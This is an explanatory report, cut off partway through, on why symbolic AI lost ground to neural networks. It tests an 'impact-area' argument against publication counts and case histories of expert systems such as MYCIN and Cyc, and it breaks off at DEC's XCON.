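# Why symbolic AI lost ground to deep learning, and whether a research paradigm can regain attention

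## What is the impact-area argument, and which two approaches does it compare?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as understanding language, recognising objects or planning. Some researchers try to write human reasoning down in explicit symbols, while others build programs that learn from examples. *Modelling Rules and Knowledge Graphs with Embeddings* traces both traditions to the early days of the field. Most AI researchers worked in the symbolic tradition for about three decades, until learned statistical models displaced it. Neural networks with many layers followed, and today most people who talk about "AI" mean a neural network.

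People still disagree about why the field moved from symbolic AI to neural networks. One explanation, which this report calls the "impact-area argument" (not an established term), is that researchers follow results on problems that people outside their own circle care about. On this view, symbolic AI stopped producing such results while neural networks produced them, and any approach that has lost its place must do the same to regain it.

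### One task, two programs

Suppose a program must sort e-mail into spam and legitimate messages. In the symbolic approach, a person who knows what spam looks like writes that knowledge down as rules, and the program tries them in order until one applies:

1. If the sender is in the recipient's address book, then the message is legitimate.
2. If the message contains the word "prize" and a link, then it is spam.
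3. If neither rule above applies, then the message is legitimate.

A message from a stranger that announces a prize and includes a link matches the second rule, so the program marks it as spam. A stranger's offer of free pills, also with a link, matches only the last rule, so the program wrongly lets it in. To fix this, the author has to read the message, work out which features identify it as spam and write another rule, this time about the word "free". People can understand every part of the program and look up the rule behind any decision.

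Symbolic AI applies this method on a larger scale, building intelligence from human-readable symbols and the rules, logic and search that operate on them. Search means trying chains of possible steps, as a chess program examines sequences of moves. An expert system is a symbolic program that applies several hundred to many thousand rules taken from human specialists.

The learning approach starts from a list of signs and gives each one a numerical weight. The program adds up the weights of the signs present in a message and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the starting weights are 2 for "prize", 0 for "free", 1 for a link and −3 for a sender in the address book, and the threshold is 2. The prize message scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the program marks it as spam. The pills offer scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the program lets it in, as the rules did.

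This time a fixed procedure corrects the numbers after each error, so nobody writes a new rule. When the program misses a spam message, the procedure adds 1 to the weight of every sign in that message and lowers the threshold by 1. When the program wrongly marks a legitimate message as spam, the procedure subtracts 1 from the weight of every sign in it and raises the threshold by 1. Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, introduced this kind of correction in the late 1950s in a machine he called the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. The table shows how the program handles two messages from strangers: the pills offer and a new colleague's legitimate note, which contains a link.

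| Message | Score | Threshold | Verdict | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills offer | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 | Legitimate (wrong) | "free" 1, link 2, threshold 1 |
| Colleague's note | 2 | 1 | Spam (wrong) | "free" 1, link 1, threshold 2 |
| Pills offer | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Legitimate (wrong) | "free" 2, link 2, threshold 1 |
| Colleague's note | 2 | 1 | Spam (wrong) | "free" 2, link 1, threshold 2 |
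| Pills offer | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 | Spam (right) | no change |
| Colleague's note | 1 | 2 | Legitimate (right) | no change |

The first correction raised the weight of links too much, so the colleague's harmless note crossed the threshold. After four errors the numbers stop changing, and the prize message still scores 3. The finished program marks a stranger's message as spam when it shows at least two of the three signs ("prize", "free", a link), and it never marks a known sender's message as spam. A person could have written this rule, but nobody did, and it isn't stated anywhere in the program, which contains four weights and a threshold.

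Methods that fit a model to data in this way are called statistical learning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many such weights. It computes many weighted sums at once and feeds their outputs into further sums. Researchers also call the tradition of building such networks connectionism. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In the spam example, a person chose the signs, but in a deep network the early layers learn from the raw text or image which signs to use.

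Hitzler (2022), in *Some advances regarding ontologies and neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence*, describes symbolic systems as transparent and able to work with little data, but sensitive to noise and unusable where the data are ambiguous. Neural networks tolerate noise and learn complex tasks from examples, but they need a great deal of data and their answers are hard to explain. The two approaches also differ in how they adapt, for example when a spammer writes "pr1ze". The rules miss the misspelling until a person notices it and updates them. A weighted sum over a fixed list of signs misses it too, but a program that keeps a weight for every word it meets needs only a few more labelled messages to catch it.

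### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made the symbolic tradition's boldest claim, the hypothesis that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system holds symbols, combines them into structures called expressions, and runs processes that turn expressions into new ones. In algebra, for example, the symbols are numbers, letters and signs, the expressions are equations, and the processes are the permitted ways of rearranging them. If the hypothesis is right, a machine that manipulates symbols in the right way can be generally intelligent, and anything generally intelligent, including people, must manipulate symbols. Newell and Simon supported it with experiments in which people solving hard puzzles worked step by step and backed out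 of dead ends, and with programs that solved the same puzzles by the same steps.

The hypothesis is substantive only if its symbols stand for something one can identify, as "prize" does. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out in 1994 that if any pattern of 0s and 1s counted as a symbol, the hypothesis would amount to the claim that a computer can simulate whatever one can digitise. A single weight in a large neural network usually doesn't stand for anything that anyone can name. A generally intelligent network would therefore count against the "necessary" half of the hypothesis, unless researchers found that it used recognisable symbols internally.

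Newell and Simon made a claim about what intelligence requires, while the impact-area argument is about what researchers do. Even if symbols are all a mind needs, researchers could still abandon symbolic AI because nobody managed to write enough of them down.

### The argument in five steps

An impact area is a problem whose solution matters to people outside the school of researchers working on it, such as speech recognition or translation. Attention, for present purposes, is whatever a field can give to an approach: working time, students, conference papers, posts and grants. Some of it is scarce. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers long saw the two approaches as mutually exclusive, and competition for funding made enemies of them. The argument then runs:

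1. A research approach gains or loses attention according to its results in impact areas.
2. Symbolic AI stopped producing such results.
3. Deep learning produced them, and it had scaling headroom, meaning that more computation and data could improve it further without a new idea.
4. Therefore the field moved from symbolic AI to deep learning.
5. A minority approach can move the field back only by the same means, which is to produce results.

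Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, summarized the middle of this argument in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He said that most of the field based AI on logic, and that this approach "did not work very well" and led to AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed. Hinton spent his career on the winning side of the dispute, so he is not a neutral source, but he also allowed that the logical approach could have worked.

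The opening claim, that attention follows results, becomes true by definition if we identify impact areas by where researchers crowd together. It needs an independent test, such as whether outsiders use the result or pay for it. The claim then fails if papers, students and grants moved to an approach before it had such results, or stayed away from one that had them. The computer scientist Michael Littman described something close to the first case in an interview with Info-Tech Research Group. Littman entered research during an earlier wave of excitement about neural networks, which "fizzled out", and observed that when AI wins attention and then loses it, there has often been a neat breakthrough in the laboratory. Such a breakthrough is not yet a result in an impact area, so if demonstrations can start a wave by themselves, results in use may explain only which waves last.

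The claim about symbolic AI would be weaker if symbolic programs kept solving some important problem better than their rivals after most researchers had left the field. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by search, is an early candidate, although it is debatable whether chess counts as an impact area. The claim about deep learning could be wrong if older statistical methods had started the gains and neural networks only joined the trend, or if each improvement needed a new idea, which would mean the method had no special room to improve.

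Even if all of that is true, it would not show that the results *caused* the move. Cheaper hardware could have produced both the results and the enthusiasm. The move may also have caused the results, because a large group of researchers produces results in whatever it works on. The useful evidence is the order of events, along with cases where results favoured one approach while money or hardware favoured the other.

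The claim about minorities is the strongest of the five, and it does not follow from the others. Results can attract attention without being the only thing that does. One approach that won researchers back through argument, a government programme or a famous advocate, before it had results, would refute the word "only". Producing results also takes people and money, so a minority needs some attention before it can gain more.

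### Woodside and Hendrycks on how the field moves

The closest written version of the argument is a 2022 forum post by Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks, two AI safety researchers who wanted to explain the machine-learning field to others working on risks from AI. They argue that metrics drive the field. An agreed numerical score simplifies the original problem, lets anyone compare unlike methods directly, and makes small gains visible, which then accumulate. They think the field is very good at reaching a goal once it has such a score, looks tractable and carries rewards.

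Woodside and Hendrycks link benchmark scores to impact areas through what they call microcosms, smaller problems that behave like the larger ones behind them. Their main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Few people need a program that names the animal in a photograph, but researchers found that success on ImageNet predicted success in many other uses of computer vision, so work on the benchmark helped elsewhere. When a benchmark lacks that property, researchers can spend years improving their scores without helping anyone outside the field.

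Woodside and Hendrycks also hold that the problem determines the paradigm, meaning the shared methods and standards of a research community. In the 1980s, many able people treated computer vision as applied mathematics, using geometry and optimisation, because mathematical solutions have attractive properties. This approach did not solve object recognition, and they had to change their methods. In Woodside and Hendrycks's view, researchers who need a problem solved have to use the method that works, even if they would prefer another. A community may be right that the current paradigm is flawed and still be wrong to expect its own favourite to replace it. They think symbolic AI followed the same pattern, with some successes before deep learning replaced it.

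The post is a set of illustrations and gives symbolic AI only two sentences, so it cannot settle the historical question. Some of its observations even count against the impact-area argument. Woodside and Hendrycks report that progress in object detection, the task of finding and labelling things in a picture, had seemed to stall for a year or two before deep learning, and that deep learning then continued the earlier trend without speeding it up. Progress stalled again, for longer, from 2017 to 2021. Deep learning took over the subfield's methods anyway, though it may well have kept the improvement going. Woodside and Hendrycks also think many researchers care more about whether work is interesting than whether it is useful, and that reviewers reward theory and complication, which lets fashions last for years.

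Woodside and Hendrycks's evidence on persuasion includes a 2014 experiment by the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, who sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted; purely random decisions would have given 77.5%. Woodside and Hendrycks conclude that experts cannot reliably judge a new approach by thinking about it, and that a field has to wait and see what lasts. The experiment only partly supports the claim that minorities win by results, because reviewers who judge inconsistently can still be open to argument. Woodside and Hendrycks also warn readers of such arguments that researchers who have not done well in deep learning have reason to believe the field needs a new paradigm, while researchers in successful laboratories have reason to believe the opposite.

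### What researchers told Vael Gates

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, and published anonymised transcripts from the 83 who agreed to share them as *Interviews*. Gates drew 92 of the 97 at random from submissions to two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, so the sample comes from inside the paradigm that won. Gates recalled that fewer than one in twenty of the people contacted replied. The questions concerned the benefits and dangers of advanced AI, so the researchers discussed why methods win in passing.

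David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, makes a similar argument from personal experience. Duvenaud had taken to Bayesian probability, a principled general theory of reasoning under uncertainty, but told Gates (2022), in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, of turning to deep learning "reluctantly", because the tools were so effective even though they were "intellectually unsatisfying". Duvenaud had come to distrust principled reasons for preferring a method, because academics need a niche and explain theirs with a story in which everyone else is misguided and their own method wins in the long run. Duvenaud clearly put results ahead of taste here, but moved from one kind of statistical learning to another, not from symbolic AI. Duvenaud also admitted to choosing a current research area partly because it was fun and within reach of a small team, when results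 alone would have meant joining a much larger effort.

The computational neuroscientist in Gates's *Interview with cvgig* (2022) agreed that comparative results steer the field but considered this a fault. Most papers at the major conferences, this researcher said, show only that a method beats its competitors and do not examine what the network has learned. The interviewee attributed this to companies, which profit from small gains over their rivals and therefore fund that kind of work. On this account, attention follows results, but the companies funding the work decide which results count. In a comment under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates remarked that Woodside and Hendrycks's passage on incentives resembled things the interviewees sometimes said.

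### Rival explanations

Several other accounts of the same history compete with the impact-area argument, and some could be true alongside it.

- **Internal failure.** Symbolic AI shrank because expert systems cost too much to build and maintain, and it would have shrunk without any rival.
- **Hardware.** The graphics processors that became cheap in the 2000s happened to suit the arithmetic of neural networks much better than the branching steps of symbolic programs.
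- **Money and institutions.** Companies with enormous stores of data backed the approach that could use them, and researchers followed the salaries and grants.
- **Cumulative advantage.** Early success brings students, funds and citations, which bring more success, so a small lead can grow whatever the merits of the method.
- **Relabelling.** Symbolic methods that worked became ordinary software, and people stopped counting them as AI.

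## How much ground did symbolic AI lose, and when?

These explanations imply different dates for the decline. If cheap graphics processors caused it, symbolic AI should not have lost ground until the 2000s. If expert systems failed for reasons unrelated to neural networks, the decline should have come earlier. People who try to date the change usually search a publication database for words typical of each school and count the results.

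### Three counts, three dates

*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a social history of the dispute between symbolic and connectionist AI, compares the number of publications from each school. A February 2018 search of Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, found 65,522 symbolic publications using terms such as "expert system", "logic programming", "theorem prover" and "Prolog" (a programming language based on logic). It found 106,278 connectionist publications using terms such as "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "deep learning" and "backprop" (short for backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust the weights in a network with several layers).

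Those totals pool all years, so they don't show when symbolic AI lost ground. To measure that, Cardon and colleagues calculated an influence ratio for the period 1935 to 2005, dividing the number of cited connectionist publications by the number of cited symbolic ones. With 600 cited connectionist publications and 400 symbolic ones, for example, the ratio would be 1.5, and a value below 1 would mean the symbolic school was ahead. They also adjusted both numbers for the total size of Web of Science, but dividing both by the same total leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio measures only the schools' relative standing, so it doesn't show whether either was growing.

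Cardon and colleagues conclude from the ratio that connectionist work led in the 1940s and 1950s, the symbolic school gradually took over from the early 1960s, and connectionist work regained the lead in the mid-1990s. Elsewhere in the article they date the symbolic lead from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, so these dates are accurate only to within a few years.

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an MIT Technology Review article by Karen Hao (2019), covered every abstract from 1993 to November 2018 in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The magazine tracked how often each word appeared per thousand words. Among the hundred most common words, those linked to rule-based systems, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", fell the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose the most. Hao concluded that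 the field had moved away from rule-based systems by the early 2000s.

A third count comes from *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, a study of national competition by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020) searched Scopus, another index of publications, for 64 keywords and calculated each keyword's share of the papers in each year. They measured the distance between two years as half the sum of the differences in these shares, ignoring signs. If one keyword fell from 70% to 40% of papers and the only other keyword rose from 30% to 60%, the distance would be 0.3. The measure runs from 0 for years with identical shares to 1 for years with no keywords in common. In both countries the mix of topics changed abruptly around 1990 and never changed back, at least partly because of a surge of papers on neural networks. The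 neural-network share then shrank quickly in the United States around 2000 and more slowly in China.

| Count | Records | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ish and colleagues | Scopus, 64 keywords | Neural networks surge and the mix of topics shifts | Around 1990 |
| Cardon and colleagues | Web of Science, two sets of keywords | Connectionist citations overtake symbolic ones | Mid-1990s |
| Hao | arXiv abstracts since 1993 | Words about rules decline, words about data rise | By the early 2000s |

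The dates differ by a decade or so, partly because the methods measure different changes. A surge in one new topic changes the mix immediately, while one school takes time to overtake another. Hao's archive also contains nothing from before 1993, so a decline that began earlier would appear to have started later than it did. All three dates are still well before 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and deep learning took off.

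### The order of events

The evidence fits a three-stage history, with statistical learning between symbolic AI and deep learning, better than a two-way contest that deep learning won. Cardon and colleagues compress this history when they write that connectionism became dominant in the mid-1990s "under the banner of deep learning", although they also report that Hinton coined the term in 2006.

**Symbolic AI lost its lead in the late 1980s and the 1990s.** According to Chauvet's *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), symbolic researchers had almost undisputed control of funding, graduate programmes, journals and conferences in the 1970s and early 1980s. Interest in neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, and by 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky was comparing meetings of the Cognitive Science Society to "connectionist pep rallies". Cardon and colleagues describe symbolic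 AI at the start of the 1990s as so weak that the term had almost disappeared from researchers' vocabulary.

**Statistical learning took over in the 1990s and 2000s.** Hao also counted how many abstracts mentioned each of five approaches, including neural networks, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another) and support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two classes of examples. The approaches competed steadily in this period, and none dominated. Support vector machines appeared in 1992 and worked very well on small datasets. Their users could also prove that training would find the best solution, which nobody could prove for neural networks. Cardon and colleagues write that from 1995 to 2007, conferences refused papers on neural networks and institutions rarely supported the research. A computer-vision researcher told them that neural networks were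 "a has-been field" until about 2010.

Deep learning displaced both rule-based AI and other learning methods after 2012. Hao's counts show neural networks pulling away from the other learning methods only after that year's image contest, by which time the rule-based vocabulary had been declining for years.

The second stage seems to clash with the influence ratio, which puts connectionists ahead from the mid-1990s, just as their supposed winter began. Much of the conflict comes from the search terms. Neither list includes support vector machines, Bayesian networks or decision trees, so connectionism could overtake symbolic AI in the ratio while losing to these other learning methods. When Cardon and colleagues mapped the 100 authors cited most in papers on "artificial intelligence", the map split into two groups, and Vladimir Vapnik, a pioneer of support vector machines, fell on the same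 side as Hinton. Statistical learning was therefore closer to neural networks than to logic in citation patterns.

Later citations may also have raised the ratio for earlier years. The ratio starts in 1935, long before anyone wrote about expert systems or deep learning, which suggests that Cardon and colleagues dated cited works by their year of publication. If so, an engineer who cited a 1997 neural-network paper in 2016 added to the connectionist score for 1997, when most machine-learning specialists were ignoring such work. Many people also used neural networks outside the main machine-learning conferences. In the RAND count, which covers all of Scopus, neural networks account for a large share of papers in the 1990s, so "out of favour" describes the leading conferences better than the literature as a whole.

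This order of events is a problem for the impact-area argument as it stands. Symbolic AI was already declining by the mid-1990s, so neither deep learning nor the graphics processors that later made it practical can have caused that decline. The argument can explain the first loss only if statistical learning produced results that mattered to outsiders in the 1990s, or if symbolic AI failed on its own.

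### What keyword counts miss

A keyword count depends on its list of words, and none of these lists is neutral. Cardon and colleagues' symbolic list includes "minimax", which is also a common term in statistics, and "tree search", which can bring up papers on game-playing programs that combine search with neural networks. It leaves out "constraint satisfaction" and "description logic", two long-standing topics in symbolic research.

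Ish and colleagues took their keywords from the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and from the programmes of three conferences held in 2018. The list included "knowledge representation" and "heuristic search" but not "expert system" or "logic programming", so their count missed most of symbolic AI. Their figures are good evidence for the neural-network surge around 1990 but don't reliably show how far symbolic AI fell. They acknowledged that the list was somewhat ad hoc and biased towards the modern idea of the field. They also found psychology papers among the results for "transfer learning", and they treated the keywords as if no paper could match more than one.

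Researchers also rename their methods, sometimes because the old name has become embarrassing. The group that revived neural networks in the 1980s called its work "parallel distributed processing" to escape the bad reputation of connectionism, and that phrase is missing from the connectionist list. On the symbolic side, builders of expert systems also called their work "knowledge engineering" or "office automation". A word can therefore become rarer in abstracts while people continue much the same work.

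The growth of AI research makes it hard to say what "losing ground" means. In the RAND data, American papers on the chosen topics increased by about 11% a year over more than five decades, which doubles the total every six or seven years. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five did not meet in 2014. Suppose symbolic work had made up 10% of the first total and 3% of the second. Its share would have fallen by more than two thirds, but the number of symbolic papers would have tripled, from about 120 to about 360. An approach can lose most of its share even if none of its researchers leave, as long as nearly all newcomers choose something else.

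### The share in 2025 and 2026

The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a useful place to look for symbolic work because it covers the whole field and has a separate track for knowledge representation and reasoning, the traditional home of logic in AI. AAAI (2026) published the main-track papers from its January 2026 meeting in 43 issues. Computer vision filled 13 of them, machine learning 11 and language processing 6. Knowledge representation and reasoning filled one, with 67 papers. Reviewers accepted about 17.5% of the roughly 23,000 main-track papers they considered, or some 4,000, so knowledge representation and reasoning made up under 2% of the accepted papers.

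That figure is only a rough measure of symbolic work. Some of the 67 papers have little to do with symbols, such as one on compressing the features of a large language model into smaller models. Symbolic work also appears elsewhere in the proceedings, under planning, search and constraint satisfaction, in issues that also cover other topics. Symbolic work can still be well regarded despite its small share. AAAI gave one of five main-track awards for outstanding papers to a paper by Ana Ozaki and Jandson Ribeiro on description logic, a formal language for defining concepts and the relations between them.

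A second estimate comes from submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025), an unofficial tally by a pseudonymous author, sorts 19,658 submissions by the main area their authors chose. Large general-purpose models, including language models, came first with just over 20%, and the tenth-largest area had 462 papers, or 2.35%. The area called "neurosymbolic & hybrid AI systems", which also covers models with built-in physical laws, is not in the top ten, so if the tally is right, it attracted at most 2.35% of submissions. However, researchers who combine a language model with a proof checker could reasonably have chosen the language-model area instead.

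Neurosymbolic papers were also scarce in earlier years. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of leading venues in language processing and computer vision, started from 172 papers published between 2017 and 2024. The language conferences ACL and EMNLP published a combined 10,723 papers over the same years, going by the yearly totals in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025). Even if all 172 had appeared there, they would have made up only 1.6% of the papers, and the survey covered vision as well. The survey team also complained that researchers often apply the label "neurosymbolic" to systems with no structured symbolic component. An earlier overview with the same main title, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), acknowledged that other researchers do neurosymbolic work without using the label.

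Hao ended the article by suggesting that the era of deep learning might soon be over, because a different technique had dominated each decade since the 1950s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, expected the 2020s to follow the pattern. More than halfway through the decade, the conference figures show no such change.

### Losing attention and losing usefulness

Publication counts measure attention, not usefulness, which depends on how many people rely on the results. A mature tool may have many users but leave researchers little to publish.

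Neural networks also lost attention despite useful results. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, and the approach became one of the first widespread commercial uses of neural networks, in banks as well as the post. A few years later, conferences were refusing LeCun's papers. This counts against the claim that attention follows results if any useful result is enough, but less so if a method has to beat its rivals. The vision researcher who spoke to Cardon and colleagues recalled that LeCun's ten-layer network performed no better than the methods then in fashion, and that LeCun blamed the shortage of data.

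Symbolic methods may now be in a similar position. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write that symbolic tools are already central to developing the most advanced models. Developers connect language models to solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers to help answer questions and to provide feedback during training. Some of these solvers handle logical problems with millions of variables. Marra and colleagues wrote the paper after a workshop on neurosymbolic methods, so they have a stake in the subject. Still, a keyword count could easily miss this kind of use. A developer who trains a language model with a proof checker may present the work as language model research, and the people who built the checker may not be counted.

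## Why did hand-written knowledge stop paying off?

Symbolic AI lost its lead in publication counts around 1990, just after the decade when industry adopted it most eagerly. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars on AI, mostly in-house. Deep learning was still more than twenty years away, so it makes sense to look first at what expert systems could do and what it took to maintain them.

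### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

Besides its rules, an expert system contains facts about the current case and a general program, the inference engine, that applies the rules to those facts. The best-documented example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and blood infections. Its main designer, Edward Shortliffe, explained in *Details of the Consultation System* that MYCIN stored each fact as an attribute, an object and a value, such as "stain, organism 1, gram-negative". Gram staining is a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups.

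MYCIN's rule 37 applies when an organism's identity is uncertain and the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and aerobic (able to grow in air). The rule concludes with a strength of 0.8 that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The strength is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much the conditions support the conclusion.

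MYCIN used backward chaining, a method that starts with a question, such as which family an organism belongs to, and works back to the data that would answer it.

1. The engine looks in an index for rules that conclude something about an organism's family, and finds rule 37.
2. It goes through the conditions in turn and asks the doctor about the stain and the shape. The doctor types "gram-negative" and "rod".
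3. The doctor doesn't know whether the organism is aerobic, so the engine makes this its new question. Suppose it finds a rule under which growth in a bottle exposed to air suggests an aerobic organism, with a strength of 0.5. It asks about the bottle, and the doctor confirms the growth.
4. The engine returns to rule 37. A set of conditions counts as only as certain as the weakest of them, which is 0.5 here, so the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
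5. The engine tries any other rules about the family and combines the results.

If the doctor typed WHY instead of an answer, MYCIN displayed the rule that had led to the question. MYCIN's engine contained no medical knowledge, so the group could replace the medical rules with others. They used the version without rules, EMYCIN, to build systems for lung tests, electronics and tax advice. EMYCIN suited diagnosis, where the program chooses among known possibilities, but worked badly for planning and design.

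In the last step of the procedure, when two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y − xy. Two rules at 0.1 give 0.19, just short of the 0.2 a hypothesis needed for MYCIN to consider it. Ten rules at 0.3 give 0.97. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book on the project, acknowledges that the method relied on only a few rules bearing on any one point. Adding more knowledge could therefore make the answers worse, because with many rules, small pieces of evidence would push every hypothesis close to certainty and the doctor could no longer tell strong candidates from weak ones.

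### Good advice that nobody used

MYCIN's advice was good. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a blinded test that they published in 1979. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

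Evaluators rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, 57.5% for the treatment actually given, and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered the infection in every case where treatment was possible, while the human prescribers missed a treatable infection seven times in total. But the test had only ten cases, and the best faculty member received 50 acceptable ratings out of 80 to MYCIN's 52. The results are therefore better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists, which was still impressive with about 450 rules, than that it beat them.

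No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly mundane reasons. Most doctors were content with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. On a busy machine this could take half an hour or even an hour. MYCIN's developers planned a ward trial but never ran it because they expected doctors to reject the program. They stopped developing MYCIN in 1978, and over the next five years new antibiotics made its knowledge badly out of date.

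The team began with the "better mousetrap" theory, that people would adopt any program that performed well on an important problem, but later called it naive. MYCIN is also a difficult case for the impact-area argument, because it produced an excellent result on a problem that outsiders cared about but they did not adopt it. The argument still holds if a result counts only once people rely on it. However, few of the obstacles to using MYCIN on hospital wards came from its rules. A learned program with the same keyboard and the same 50 questions would probably have fared no better.

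### Getting knowledge out of specialists

Writing the rules was another difficulty, which the MYCIN team called the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. A programmer called a knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist, settled on a vocabulary and wrote a first set of rules. The two then ran the program on real cases and corrected the rules behind its mistakes. Specialists found it much easier to criticise a conclusion about a particular patient than to state general principles, and the first version of a rule was often too broad. The work therefore took much of the specialist's time, and the team noticed that specialists seemed to have less time to spare as the subject became more complex.

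The team built editing tools so that specialists could enter rules without a programmer, but expected these to be enough only for very simple subjects. They considered writing a program to read medical journals, but decided that simplifying the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules. They had no tools for reconciling the views of specialists who used different concepts, so they put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

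They also lacked the resources to try learning rules from cases, a method that faces the credit assignment problem. If a chain of several rules ends in a wrong answer, someone has to work out which rule was at fault, and the MYCIN team left that decision to the specialist. Backpropagation solves this problem for the weights of a neural network, which can each change by a small amount. A written rule can't be adjusted this way, because it is either in the program or not.

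Even a correct rule left out much of what the specialist knew. MYCIN stored coincidences, statistical patterns, causes and definitions in the same form. If a disease led to a second condition that led to a symptom, the rule might connect the disease directly to the symptom. Leaving out the middle step did not harm MYCIN's advice, but when the team built a tutoring program on the same rules, they found that students could not make sense of them. The team even declined to publish the rules for doctors, who would not have been able to see the reasons behind them. Anyone who later had to change a rule faced the same difficulty.

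### Outside the rules

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had been calling for programs with common sense since 1958. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes expert systems as "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. When a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. MYCIN had no rules about death or about what happens to a patient during treatment. It also rejected the name of any bacterium that its developers had not entered, including the cause of Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished.

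McCarthy acknowledged that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so MYCIN worked reasonably well as long as its user supplied the common sense. But when he told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a baby in the womb, came from a male patient, the program accepted it. The designers had given MYCIN a rule that male patients are not pregnant, so that it would not ask pointless questions about pregnancy. It had no rule connecting amniotic fluid with pregnancy, though someone who knows what pregnancy is would need neither rule.

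The designers may not have written enough rules, but McCarthy suspected that the rule format was also to blame. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a part of the same lecture, he pointed out that everyone knows two objects often make a noise when they collide. People can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or silence. A rule ties a fact to one use, so its author has to foresee every use and write a rule for each. McCarthy wanted more researchers to look for better ways of expressing such facts, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that no set of explicit rules could capture everyday know-how.

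### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense. The project began at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies, and moved to a new company, Cycorp, ten years later. Cyc's staff used a formal logical language to record facts that encyclopaedias leave out, such as that people who have died stay dead. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough of this knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest with much less help.

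Before the Cyc project began, Lenat and other leading researchers estimated that it would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held about 25 to 30 million statements and had taken about 2,000 person-years of work. Estimates of its total cost range from about $120 million to $200 million.

Cycorp stayed in business and found some customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to help medical researchers query its patient records. But Cyc never became able to teach itself by reading, and few researchers outside the company built on it. *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM history column about AI in the 1990s, calls the systematic encoding of background knowledge a failure. Lenat still defended the approach, arguing in a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that Cyc's explicit reasoning could make up for the unreliability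 of large language models.

Lack of effort can't easily explain Cyc's outcome, since the work done falls within the founders' own estimate. Cyc also had decades of continuous funding, which few AI projects have had. It might have done better with a different design, or with rivals able to test and copy it, but Cycorp kept most of the knowledge base private, so outsiders had little chance to find out.

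### The upkeep of XCON

XCON, a rule-based system used by the large American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), had more success than MYCIN or Cyc. Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers as a list of parts, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical staff checked every order by hand, which delayed production. DEC had repeatedly failed to automate the task with ordinary programs before John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the system, which he called R1 and DEC renamed XCON.

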